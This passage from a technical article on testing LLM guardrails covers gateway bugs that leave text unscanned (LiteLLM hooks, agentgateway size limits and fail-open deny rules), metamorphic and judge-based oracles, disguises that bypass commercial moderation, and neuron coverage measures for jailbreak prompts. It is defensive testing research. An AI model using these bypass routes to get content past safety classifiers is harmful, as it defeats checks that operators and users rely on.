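A coverage report could have exposed this bug if the tests sent chat requests to a running gateway. The lines that search for banned words would never execute, so the report would mark them as uncovered, and a developer who looked into why would soon find the false condition that skips them. But fuzzing harnesses often call a single function directly because it is faster. LiteLLM's documentation lists "completion" first among the labels for this hook, so someone writing a harness would quite likely pass that one. The scanning code would then run and the report would show it as covered, even though the real gateway never ran it for a chat request.

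The flaw violates the simple property that a message containing a banned word must not reach the model. Sending one such message through the running gateway would have exposed the flaw without any fuzzing. The same check on the hook alone, with the label "completion", would have passed. A tester therefore has reason to test both the gateway and the hook, since a hang can go unnoticed at the gateway, and a hook that the gateway never properly calls can appear to work when tested alone.

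### Text outside the scan

A size limit can also leave text unscanned. Agentgateway, an open-source project hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, lets operators write rules that block requests according to their content. To save memory, it keeps only a set number of bytes of each request for the rules to inspect. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, reports that before version 1.4.0 the rules received only the first part of an oversized request, with no sign that anything was missing, while the gateway forwarded the whole request. Content that a rule would have blocked could therefore get through if it came after the first part. Guan found this during a security review.

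Since version 1.4.0, a rule that tries to read the full body of an oversized request gets an error instead of a fragment. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* explains that a "require" rule denies the request if the gateway can't evaluate it, while a "deny" rule that can't be evaluated counts as not matching. A rule such as "deny if the body contains this phrase" therefore still fails open on oversized requests. The documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules where a failed check has to block the request.

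Operators can also turn on a separate buffering policy, which by default rejects requests over its limit. According to agentgateway, the default limit is 2 MiB, or 32 MiB for requests sent to a language model.

Fuzzers are poorly suited to finding this kind of fault because a message over the limit gets a normal response. Fuzzers such as AFL also favour short inputs, and IBM's template for an Atheris harness takes at most 100 characters from the fuzzer. To find the fault, a test would have to compare the text the rules received with the text the gateway forwarded.

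The same comparison applies to another group of flaws that Guan describes. Four gateways tested in earlier research, including agentgateway and LiteLLM, all let the arguments of a tool call alter other parts of the outgoing request, such as its path or headers. Each gateway had translated one message format into another without preserving the boundaries between fields. The gateways used different programming languages and network libraries, so they probably had not all copied the same bug.

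Guan also found that agentgateway could resume a session from one route while applying the permissions of a different route. Triggering this bug takes at least two requests in the right order, so a harness that resets for each input and sends only one request couldn't reach it, however good the coverage feedback. For bugs that depend on the order of requests, IBM's documentation includes instructions for RESTler, a Microsoft fuzzer that generates sequences of requests.

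Vendors document other gaps as product limits. TrueFoundry's gateway doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed replies, which arrive in pieces, because those guardrails need the complete text. API7's gateway runs no guardrail on its file routes, so a file can contain text that the same guardrail would block in a chat message. The usage records don't flag the omission, and API7 warns that a fail-closed setting doesn't prevent it. A fuzzer would not report either gap, because the software is working as its developers intended. An operator can find them only by comparing the documentation with the traffic the guardrail is supposed to cover.

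### Bugs in the libraries beneath a classifier

A model-based classifier also depends on software that loads the model, converts text into tokens and does the arithmetic. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 313 bug fixes from 2024 in two libraries that do this for language models, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. Of these bugs, 169 caused crashes, 120 produced wrong results without a crash, 15 wasted time or memory and 3 caused hangs.

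An oracle that detects only crashes would have missed the 38% that gave wrong results. The true share could be higher, since users are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong number. The proportions may also be different for guardrails, because both libraries contain a lot of code for generating text, which a simple classifier doesn't use.

One silent bug in vLLM could cause incorrect output when the maximum text length wasn't a multiple of another size setting. Jiang and colleagues also mention that misplacing a special token, such as the marker that opens a text, can disrupt the input and lead the model to a wrong result. A fault like that could shift a classifier's score on every message while the guardrail kept returning verdicts as usual.

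The most common cause of bugs in both Transformers (32%) and vLLM (48%) was misuse of an interface, where one piece of code calls another with the wrong value or leaves out a necessary condition. Of the 114 interface bugs in the study, 65 caused a crash and 40 gave wrong results. LiteLLM's mismatched label was a similar mistake.

The libraries' own tests caught very few of these bugs. In Transformers, only 14 of the 230 bugs made a test fail when a developer introduced them. Jiang and colleagues ran the test suite against 139 of the bugs to find out why it had missed them.

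| Why the tests missed the bug | Share of 139 bugs |
| --- | --- |
| No test ran the faulty function | 32.4% |
| Tests ran the function, but not the case that triggers the bug | 41.7% |
| Tests ran all the faulty lines, but did not check for the wrong result | 25.9% |

A coverage report would show the functions that no test ran, and probably some of the missing cases, if they have their own branch. It would show no gap for the remaining quarter of the bugs. Jiang and colleagues add that weak checks may be more common than that figure suggests, because a bug that no test reaches may also lack a check that would catch it.

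One example comes from MBart, a translation model. A function that resizes the model's vocabulary also replaced a component that scales its values. The replacement didn't scale them. A test ran this code and confirmed that the new table of values had the right dimensions, but didn't check the scaling.

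## How a test can tell that a verdict is wrong

A developer who had thought of MBart's scaling could have calculated the right values and compared them with the program's, but no calculation gives the right verdict on a new text. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls it a bottleneck, because researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs and paid much less attention to checking what programs do with them.

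Crashes are easy to recognise as failures. Barr and colleagues call a crash an implicit oracle because a tester can identify one without knowing what the program is for. Fuzzing works so well with crashes because the rule "do not crash" holds for nearly every input, including inputs that nobody foresaw.

An oracle can fall short in two ways. Let $D(a)$ mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour $a$, and $G(a)$ that $a$ really is correct. A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete oracle accepts all correct behaviour:

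$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

The crash oracle is nearly complete for a guardrail, since a guardrail that works properly hardly ever crashes. But it is far from sound, because it accepts every wrong verdict. The oracles further down this table can catch more wrong verdicts, but most are slower and sometimes reject correct behaviour.

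| Oracle | Failures it can expose | Failures it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash or time-out | Crashes and hangs | Anything that ends in a normal verdict |
| Stated invariant | Text never scanned, impossible scores, some parsing errors | Wrong verdicts on text that the classifier did receive |
| Differential test | Parsing errors and wrong verdicts on which two programs disagree | Mistakes that both programs make |
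| Metamorphic test | Semantic bypasses and false alarms that appear when the wording changes | Texts that the classifier misjudges in every wording |
| Judging model | Semantic bypasses and false alarms in general | Texts that the judge misjudges too |
| Human labels | Semantic bypasses and false alarms in general | Texts that nobody has labelled, or on which people disagree |

### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold on every run. A classifier's score, for example, must be a number between 0 and 1. The harness can check this after each input and crash on purpose if the condition fails, so an ordinary fuzzer will report the violation.

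Even this simple check can expose a serious fault. If an arithmetic error produces the value "not a number", every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A guardrail that blocks texts that score at least 0.5 would then let the text through without crashing.

A more useful invariant is that the classifier receives all the text that the model receives. To check this, the harness has to record what each one receives and compare the two, allowing for any clean-up the guardrail does before scanning. This check would have exposed LiteLLM's inactive hooks and the oversized requests that agentgateway scanned only in part, without anyone having to judge whether the text was harmful. Like the crash rule, it applies to every input, so it suits a fuzzer. But a classifier can satisfy both invariants and still give a harmful text a score of 0.001.

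Someone also has to think of the invariant. Some tools infer invariants from the conditions that hold in every observed run of a program, but if the program is faulty, the inferred invariants can describe the fault. A tool applied to LiteLLM's handling of chat requests could have inferred that the hook never scans anything. People are supposed to weed out such mistakes, but in one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, participants misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that a tool had inferred from Java programs.

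### Differential tests

A differential test gives the same input to two programs. If both are supposed to implement the same behaviour, a mismatch shows that at least one has a bug (*Intramorphic Testing*, 2022).

Comparing two programs that should agree works well for parts of a guardrail. Two parsers for the same message format should find the same fields, and the guardrail's decoder should produce the same text as the decoder in the application behind it. If they differ, the classifier may be judging different text from what the model receives. The test misses any mistake that both programs make, and independent teams do make the same mistakes. Guan found one kind of field-boundary flaw in four separate gateways, so comparing two of them might have shown no mismatch.

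Safety classifiers from different companies have no common specification. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on identical content, using sentences that each made a hateful statement about "all" or "some" members of a group. Their university's Annenberg School for Communication reports that the systems' verdicts were more consistent for race, gender and sexual orientation than for groups based on education, interests or class. When two systems disagree, one may have made an error or the companies may have different policies, and the test doesn't distinguish these cases. Odena and Goodfellow's comparison of two versions of one network avoids the policy problem, but a mismatch still doesn't show which version is right.

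### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test needs only one program. It compares the program's results on related inputs, so the tester doesn't have to know the correct result for any of them. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates $e^x$. A tester may not know the value of $e^{0.3}$, but can check that the program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1.

For a safety classifier, let $v(x)$ be the verdict on a text $x$, let $T$ be a change to the text, and write $x \equiv T(x)$ if the change preserves the meaning. The test is then

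$$x \equiv T(x) \;\Rightarrow\; v(x) = v(T(x)).$$

It reports a fault when the left side is true and the right side is false.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from a classifier that scores a model's replies for safety, with higher scores meaning safer. The reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier judged the first safe and the second unsafe. Both replies are polite refusals, so at least one verdict must be wrong. Since polite refusals are safe, the second verdict is a false alarm.

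Only the second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe. This difference in meaning doesn't matter here, because the change only has to preserve whatever the correct verdict depends on.

An ordinary fuzzer's random edits don't preserve even that. If AFL subtracts 3 from the code for the letter "w", "The shop is now open" becomes "The shop is not open". Flipping a single bit can turn "cook" into "book". In plain English text, one in eight single-bit flips produces invalid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The damage accumulates because the fuzzer edits inputs it has already edited.

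If an edit destroys a text's meaning, a changed verdict is no longer evidence of a fault. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 altered versions of harmful texts. The edits turn 100 of them into harmless nonsense, which the classifier correctly allows, and it wrongly allows 1% of the other 900. The test reports 109 faults, but only 9 are real.

Even edits meant to preserve a text's meaning often change it. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, with tasks such as answering questions and detecting sentiment. They checked 967 of the reported faults by hand and found that 62% were real. The most common cause of spurious reports was the edit itself. In one case, a routine meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about Chile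 unanswerable. *AEON* (2022), which proposes a way to filter out bad test cases, reports that 44% of the generated cases in its evaluation were spurious.

A tester can filter out altered texts that seem too different from the original, usually with a model that scores how similar two texts are. But the score then becomes part of the oracle, so its mistakes carry over into the test's results. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) makes this point about its own similarity score for outputs.

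Passing a metamorphic test proves little, because a classifier can be consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for their original questions, so they could count how often this happened. In about 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test failed, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the cases where the original answer was wrong. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the model's answers were inconsistent, which exposed some errors that the labelled answers could not. None of the tasks involved safety, so the proportions may differ for a guardrail.

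### Tests of commercial content moderation

The most direct evidence comes from content moderation, where companies screen posts with classifiers much like those in guardrails. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Perspective, moderation services from Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models.

They began by looking at how people disguise harmful posts. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from existing English and Chinese collections and labelled 1,476 as toxic, of which 121 also appeared to be deliberately disguised. From these, the researchers derived eleven kinds of change. Six work on characters, four on words and one on whole sentences. They wanted each change to preserve the meaning, be something a real user might do, and have a clear definition.

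The researchers took abusive texts, spam and pornography that a system had already flagged, applied one kind of change, and submitted the altered versions. They counted an error each time the system no longer flagged the text. The error rate is the share of altered texts that the system missed. Because the original was harmful and the system had flagged it, a changed verdict is a semantic bypass, provided the altered text is still harmful.

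The highest error rates were 83.9% for Google, 52.2% for Baidu, 82.5% for Huawei and 91.2% for the academic models. Each figure is for the worst combination of change and content, so it is a poor guide to typical performance. Baidu's and Huawei's systems made no errors on some changes, and every system passed all the tests for one of the eleven changes. Wang and colleagues think the commercial systems did better than the academic ones because they use rules to clean up text before classifying it. The products have probably changed since 2023.

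To check that the altered texts were still harmful, two annotators rated 1,100 of them, 100 for each kind of change. They rated the texts for toxicity without the originals beside them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism, and the annotators largely agreed. A few altered texts may have lost their harmful meaning, but far too few to explain error rates above 80%.

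The error rates cover only texts that a system flagged in their original form, because the researchers dropped the rest. Perspective had flagged only 168 of 537 pornographic texts, so the other 369 were left out of the test. They may have been the clearest failures, but the error rates from a metamorphic test that starts from flagged texts don't include them.

The researchers trained their own abuse detector, then retrained it after adding 300 altered texts that had fooled it. Its error rates on the various kinds of change fell from between 12.0% and 81.4% to between 0% and 5.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary text barely changed (91.5% before, 91.2% after). But the second test used the same kinds of change as the added training data. It therefore shows that developers can repair a known weakness with a few hundred examples, but not how the detector would handle kinds of change outside the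 eleven.

### What later work has added

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, applied the design to speech, testing five commercial products with 14 kinds of change. The highest error rate for each product ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended metamorphic safety tests to several languages. It also describes JailGuard, a defence based on the same idea. JailGuard alters an incoming message in several ways and treats widely differing responses as a sign of an attack.

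Pinneri and Louizos tested ordinary paraphrases instead of disguised text, and six open models that act as safety classifiers for AI systems instead of content moderation systems. A language model reworded each reply, and the researchers counted how often at least one rewording changed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the replies that a classifier had confidently judged safe, but for 36–75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe, depending on the classifier. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they preserved the meaning, so some of these changes may be spurious. Even so, the gap is large, and the more frequent change, from unsafe to safe, is the one that matters for semantic bypasses.

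They then trained the classifiers to score all paraphrases of a reply similarly. One version used the average score as the target. This often produced the fewest changed verdicts, but apparently by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A classifier that calls everything safe would pass every metamorphic test. A second version, with a more cautious target, also reduced the number of changed verdicts, and accuracy rose for five of the six classifiers.

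Unlike the 2023 study, this one also tested styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. With these styles, retraining Meta's Llama Guard 3 reduced how often it changed its verdict on replies it had confidently judged unsafe, from 58% to 37%, but increased how often it did so on replies it had confidently judged safe, from 6% to 10%.

### Judging models and human labels

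To catch a text that a classifier misjudges in every wording, the tester needs an independent judgment of whether the text is harmful. One source is a judging model, a language model that the tester asks for a verdict. This is a second safety classifier, and if it were always right, the operator could use it as the guardrail instead. It can still be useful as an oracle, because a test can use a slower and more expensive model and the tester can show it both the original text and the altered one.

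Judging models are least reliable on unusual text, which is the kind a fuzzer produces. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on replies that researchers had obtained by attacking language models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The set was harder than average because people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But a fuzzer's reported bypasses are also texts that a judge has already flagged.

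Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some topics the four judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three had all misjudged.

The changes that a metamorphic test makes can also mislead the judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If the judge and the classifier both miss the harm in the altered text, the tester never learns of the bypass. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

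Human labels are the usual standard for checking all other oracles, but people are slow. At the speed Meta reports, its classifier can judge about 39,000 full-length texts in an hour, while a person taking ten seconds per text would need about 108 hours. Barr and colleagues write that people take longer to understand arbitrary, machine-made inputs than realistic ones, so a fuzzer's output is especially slow to label.

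People also disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between annotators who judged whether prompts were harmful, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study deliberately used borderline prompts, and a classifier trained on the annotators' labels still did slightly better than one trained on the original labels for the same prompts. Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, partly because they worked from different clinical frameworks. For texts like these, there may be no single correct verdict for a test to check against.

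### Fuzzing with a better oracle

The crash oracle is only a default. A tester can put a metamorphic test in the harness and make the program crash whenever two verdicts differ. The fuzzer will then save the texts responsible, so it can find semantic bypasses. This is practical, and *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using language models to add such checks to existing fuzzing harnesses.

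But coverage would contribute very little to finding them. A fuzzer generates inputs, judges the results and decides which inputs to keep. Code coverage affects only the last step, and in the toy guardrail it didn't help the fuzzer choose between allowed texts. The generator would also have to change, because random byte edits break the metamorphic test. Once the tester has replaced both the generator and the oracle, those two would account for nearly all the errors found. The 2023 moderation study found error rates above 80% without coverage feedback, sending each altered text to the system once.

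*Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) replaced ordinary code coverage as feedback with a measure designed for metamorphic tests, and found 41% more bugs in a case study on database systems. But database systems run different code for different queries, whereas a trained model runs almost the same code on a text and its paraphrase.

Coverage is more useful when combined with an invariant or a differential test of the parsing code. Suppose a guardrail doesn't scan tool-call arguments when they arrive inside a second layer of encoding. Coverage can guide the fuzzer through both decoders, and the test then fails because the unscanned arguments violate the invariant that all text must reach the classifier.

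## Measuring coverage inside the neural network

A classifier runs nearly the same code on every text, but the numbers it calculates along the way differ from text to text. Since 2017, researchers have proposed at least a dozen ways to measure how much of this internal activity a set of tests covers. Researchers call these measures neuron coverage. A fuzzer can use one instead of code coverage, keeping each input that produces activity no earlier input produced.

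### Counting active neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called its activation. In the original measure, from Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore, a neuron is covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a threshold. Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $a_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ the threshold. Then

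$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T \,\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

The score depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester chooses. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. One input covers four of them (67%) with a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

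With a low threshold, coverage quickly nears its maximum. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits covered almost every neuron in a digit classifier. After that, a fuzzer has almost no new coverage left to find, as when it has tried every branch of the toy guardrail.

Later measures are harder to exhaust.

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| k-multisection coverage | Each neuron's range of activations during training, cut into k sections, counts as k targets |
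| Boundary coverage | Activations below or above the range seen in training |
| Strong activation coverage | Activations above that range only |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer |
| Top-k patterns | Different sets of k most active neurons |

The coverage measures in the top three rows of the table require the training data, or a good substitute, to establish each neuron's normal range. A company that deploys someone else's classifier may not have that data.

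All of these measures treat neurons more or less separately, although neurons in a layer work together. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, instead measures how widely a layer's activations spread out and how they vary together. For a layer with $m$ neurons, the score is

$$\text{NLC} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\right|,$$

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}$, is far from zero when two neurons tend to rise and fall together or in opposition. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance.

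This score can fall when a tester adds tests. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single neuron. Two inputs with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5.

NLC's inventors suggest ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come before +10 and −10, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. In the opposite order, it reaches 100 and stays there. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to work out what share of the network remains untested.

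### TensorFuzz and the nearest neighbour

Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, TensorFuzz, doesn't count neurons at all. It records the activations of one or more chosen layers as a list of numbers, $a(x)$, and compares this list with those of the inputs it has already kept. If $Q$ is the set of kept inputs, a new input $x$ counts as new coverage when

$$\min_{x' \in Q} \lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert > L,$$

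where $L$ is a distance that the tester sets. The minimum distance matters because almost every input produces slightly different activations, so without it the fuzzer would keep nearly everything. An approximate search finds the nearest neighbour quickly. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits, the raw scores that the network produces just before its final probabilities, or the layer before them.

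The rest of the loop resembles AFL's, though TensorFuzz alters recent inputs more often. It adds random noise to images, and deletes, inserts or replaces single characters in text. The tester supplies an oracle, which TensorFuzz applies to the network's output.

The first experiment was a search for numerical errors. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce the value "not a number". The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in its data set triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

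The second experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers, a change developers make to get a smaller, faster model. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then altered test images, within a limit on how much any pixel could change, and found a disagreement for about 70% of the images it started from. With the same number of alterations, random search found no new disagreements.

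The third experiment tested a small language model trained on Shakespeare to continue a passage one character at a time. The model was not supposed to repeat a word too often or produce any of ten banned words. TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. Both got the model to repeat words too often, but TensorFuzz got it to produce six of the banned words and random search only one. Each method ran only once, so some of that gap could be luck.

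These are real gains over random search, and the oracles were simple enough to apply automatically. But random search is a weak baseline. A stronger method would use the model's own scores to guide the search towards an error. Odena and Goodfellow argue that this may not help find "not a number" values, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to one. Their argument doesn't extend to missed detections, because a classifier's score shows how close a text is to the threshold.

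### Early doubts, from image classifiers

Other researchers soon asked whether high neuron coverage helped find errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that misclassified inputs are spread throughout the space that these measures divide up. If so, covering more of that space does not especially help find them. The paper suggests that earlier successes probably came from searching for errors rather than from coverage. DeepXplore, for instance, searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed. The criticism fits TensorFuzz less well, since it altered inputs at random and still beat random search.

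For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it on the resulting images, for a total of 100 models. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one kind of robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no significant correlation with the other. The only positive correlation, also weak, was for strong activation coverage on one of the two data sets.

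In this part of the study, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every model, so a high score meant that those images activated more of one model's neurons than another's. Because this compares models rather than tests, it doesn't show whether a high-coverage set of tests would find more errors in a given model. Their retraining experiment comes closer to answering that question. They checked whether a model gained more robustness from retraining when the attack images had added more coverage, and found no positive correlation for any measure.

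Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons while searching for errors, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight models that classified images or steered cars. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, of which only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

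Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative) and sometimes biased the models' predictions towards a few classes. This may be partly because an algorithm with two goals has to compromise between them. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't conclude that it is useless.

### Errors and noise in language models

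All of that evidence comes from images. The most thorough study on text is *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven coverage measures on language models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Most of the tasks were classification, such as sorting news stories or judging whether a review is positive.

The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Both sets contained small changes to characters or words, which left the model's prediction unchanged in the "noise" set but made it wrong in the "error" set. The researchers then measured how much coverage rose when they added each set to the original texts.

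Adding errors raised almost every measure, but the comparison with noise makes this result less encouraging. The table gives the averages for encoder-only models, such as BERT.

| Measure | Rise from adding noise (percentage points) | Rise from adding errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 | 19.8 |
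| Strong activation coverage | 19.4 | 20.1 |

Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of errors over noise at 0.32% across all models and measures. One sentence in their results gives 0.28%, and the figures in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences are statistically significant, so errors probably produce slightly more new activity than noise. But by any of these figures, the effect is too small to be much use to a fuzzer, which would keep harmless misspellings almost as readily as texts that fool the model.

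The boundary measures show why. Both kinds of alteration push many neurons outside their usual range, presumably because the models saw few such texts in training. Unusual text does this whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of them. A useful measure should score the original texts highest, a large set of near-copies lower, and a smaller set of near-copies lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on tasks where the model writes text. NLC and its order-dependent version accounted for many of the failures. In another test, 30 of 33 combinations correctly ranked sets by how well they represented different categories.

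The design of the near-copy experiment comes from the study that introduced NLC, and Kim and colleagues dispute that design. They argue that coverage and diversity are different, so a more diverse test set need not have higher coverage. This objection matters for deciding which coverage measure is correct, but it matters less to a tester who only wants to know when a large test set consists mostly of near-copies, since most of the measures did detect this.

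### What guidance adds to a text fuzzer

Ren and colleagues also built a coverage-guided fuzzer for text. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The fuzzer recorded an altered text as an error if it changed the model's prediction, and kept it for further alteration if it only raised coverage.

Random alteration produced 1,589 errors. Guidance by plain neuron coverage produced 1,604, strong activation coverage 1,801, and boundary coverage 1,815. All three together produced 2,045. That is 456 more errors than random alteration in 10,000 texts, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results.

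The increase from 1,589 to 2,045 is 29%, which would be worthwhile if it came from coverage and took little extra effort, but neither is certain. The random baseline appears to have altered only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer could alter a text again after keeping it. Several alterations in a row are more likely to change a prediction than one, so some of the gain may come from repeated editing. They are also more likely to change the text's meaning, in which case the new prediction may be right.

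The combined guidance took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks. Random alteration, at its existing success rate, would need roughly 2,900 more texts to find as many errors. Ren and colleagues give no running time for the random method, so their results don't show which method would find more errors in the same time.

### Harmless prompts that raise coverage

None of the tasks in that study involved safety. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron coverage on prompts meant to make a chat model produce harmful content. The prompts came from two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, and the chat models were Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters.

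They started with a set of harmful prompts and added one of four things: more harmful prompts, rewordings of existing ones, harmless instructions, or prompts that had gotten a harmful answer. They argue that a good coverage measure for safety testing should rise most for the successful attacks and hardly at all for the rewordings and harmless instructions.

The table shows the average change relative to the original set. The neuron-level average combines plain neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, NLC and a measure based on TensorFuzz. Wei and colleagues propose RACC as an alternative.

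| Prompts added | Neuron-level, SorryBench | Neuron-level, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful prompts | +8.75% | +7.90% | +5.82% | +11.02% |
| Rewordings | +7.77% | +21.65% | +1.74% | +6.74% |
| Harmless instructions | +21.56% | +43.26% | +0.76% | +2.68% |
| Successful attacks | +9.60% | +12.89% | +7.67% | +17.89% |

Harmless instructions raised the neuron-level average more than twice as much as successful attacks did. This makes sense if the measures respond to novelty in general, because a request for a recipe differs more from a set of harmful prompts than another harmful prompt does. A fuzzer that followed this feedback would favor harmless instructions over the attacks it is meant to find.

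The averages combine measures that changed by very different amounts. Plain neuron coverage barely changed, because the original prompts already covered nearly 100% of neurons. Top-k coverage rose by 28% and 83% on the two collections, but it started at about 1% and 5% of neurons, so the absolute changes were small. The measure based on TensorFuzz rose by 30% and 39%.

### Directions instead of neurons

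RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) builds on evidence that language models represent some concepts as directions in their internal activity, so that the activity shifts along a concept's direction when a text involves that concept. RACC records movement along only a few safety-related directions.

To find the directions, Wei and colleagues run a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts through the model. They record the activity $h(x)$ at several middle layers and apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. They keep the top 64. If $\mu_0$ is the average activity over the calibration set and $v_j$ is direction number $j$, a prompt's score in that direction is

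$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu_0).$$

The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. This is neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons. Others count the pairs of directions that a prompt activates together, or how many of 32 clusters of calibration prompts the tests reach.

Harmless instructions added little to RACC coverage, as the table shows, and the same was true on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. This makes RACC useful for sorting test prompts. Wei and colleagues mixed useful test prompts with an equal number of rewordings and harmless instructions, then used coverage to select half of the mixture. A random selection would contain about 50% useful prompts. Selecting by RACC's combined score gave 70% on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench, while selecting by the neuron-level average gave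 25% and 38%, worse than choosing at random.

RACC's combined score also rose by 52% when a set of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, while the neuron-level average rose by 1%. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that neuron coverage tracks diversity. The choice of measures may partly explain the difference. Boundary, strong activation and k-multisection coverage did well in Ren and colleagues' tests, but Wei and colleagues left them out because they considered it impractical to find every neuron's normal range from a large model's training data.

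The evidence that RACC favours successful attacks is weaker. On Vicuna and SorryBench, successful attacks raised the combined score by 7.63% and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. Wei and colleagues later varied RACC's settings on Vicuna. At the default settings, their tables show that ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage more than successful attacks did in 10 of 12 comparisons (six measures on two collections). This contradicts their statement that successful attacks consistently raised coverage more.

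### What the calibration set leaves out

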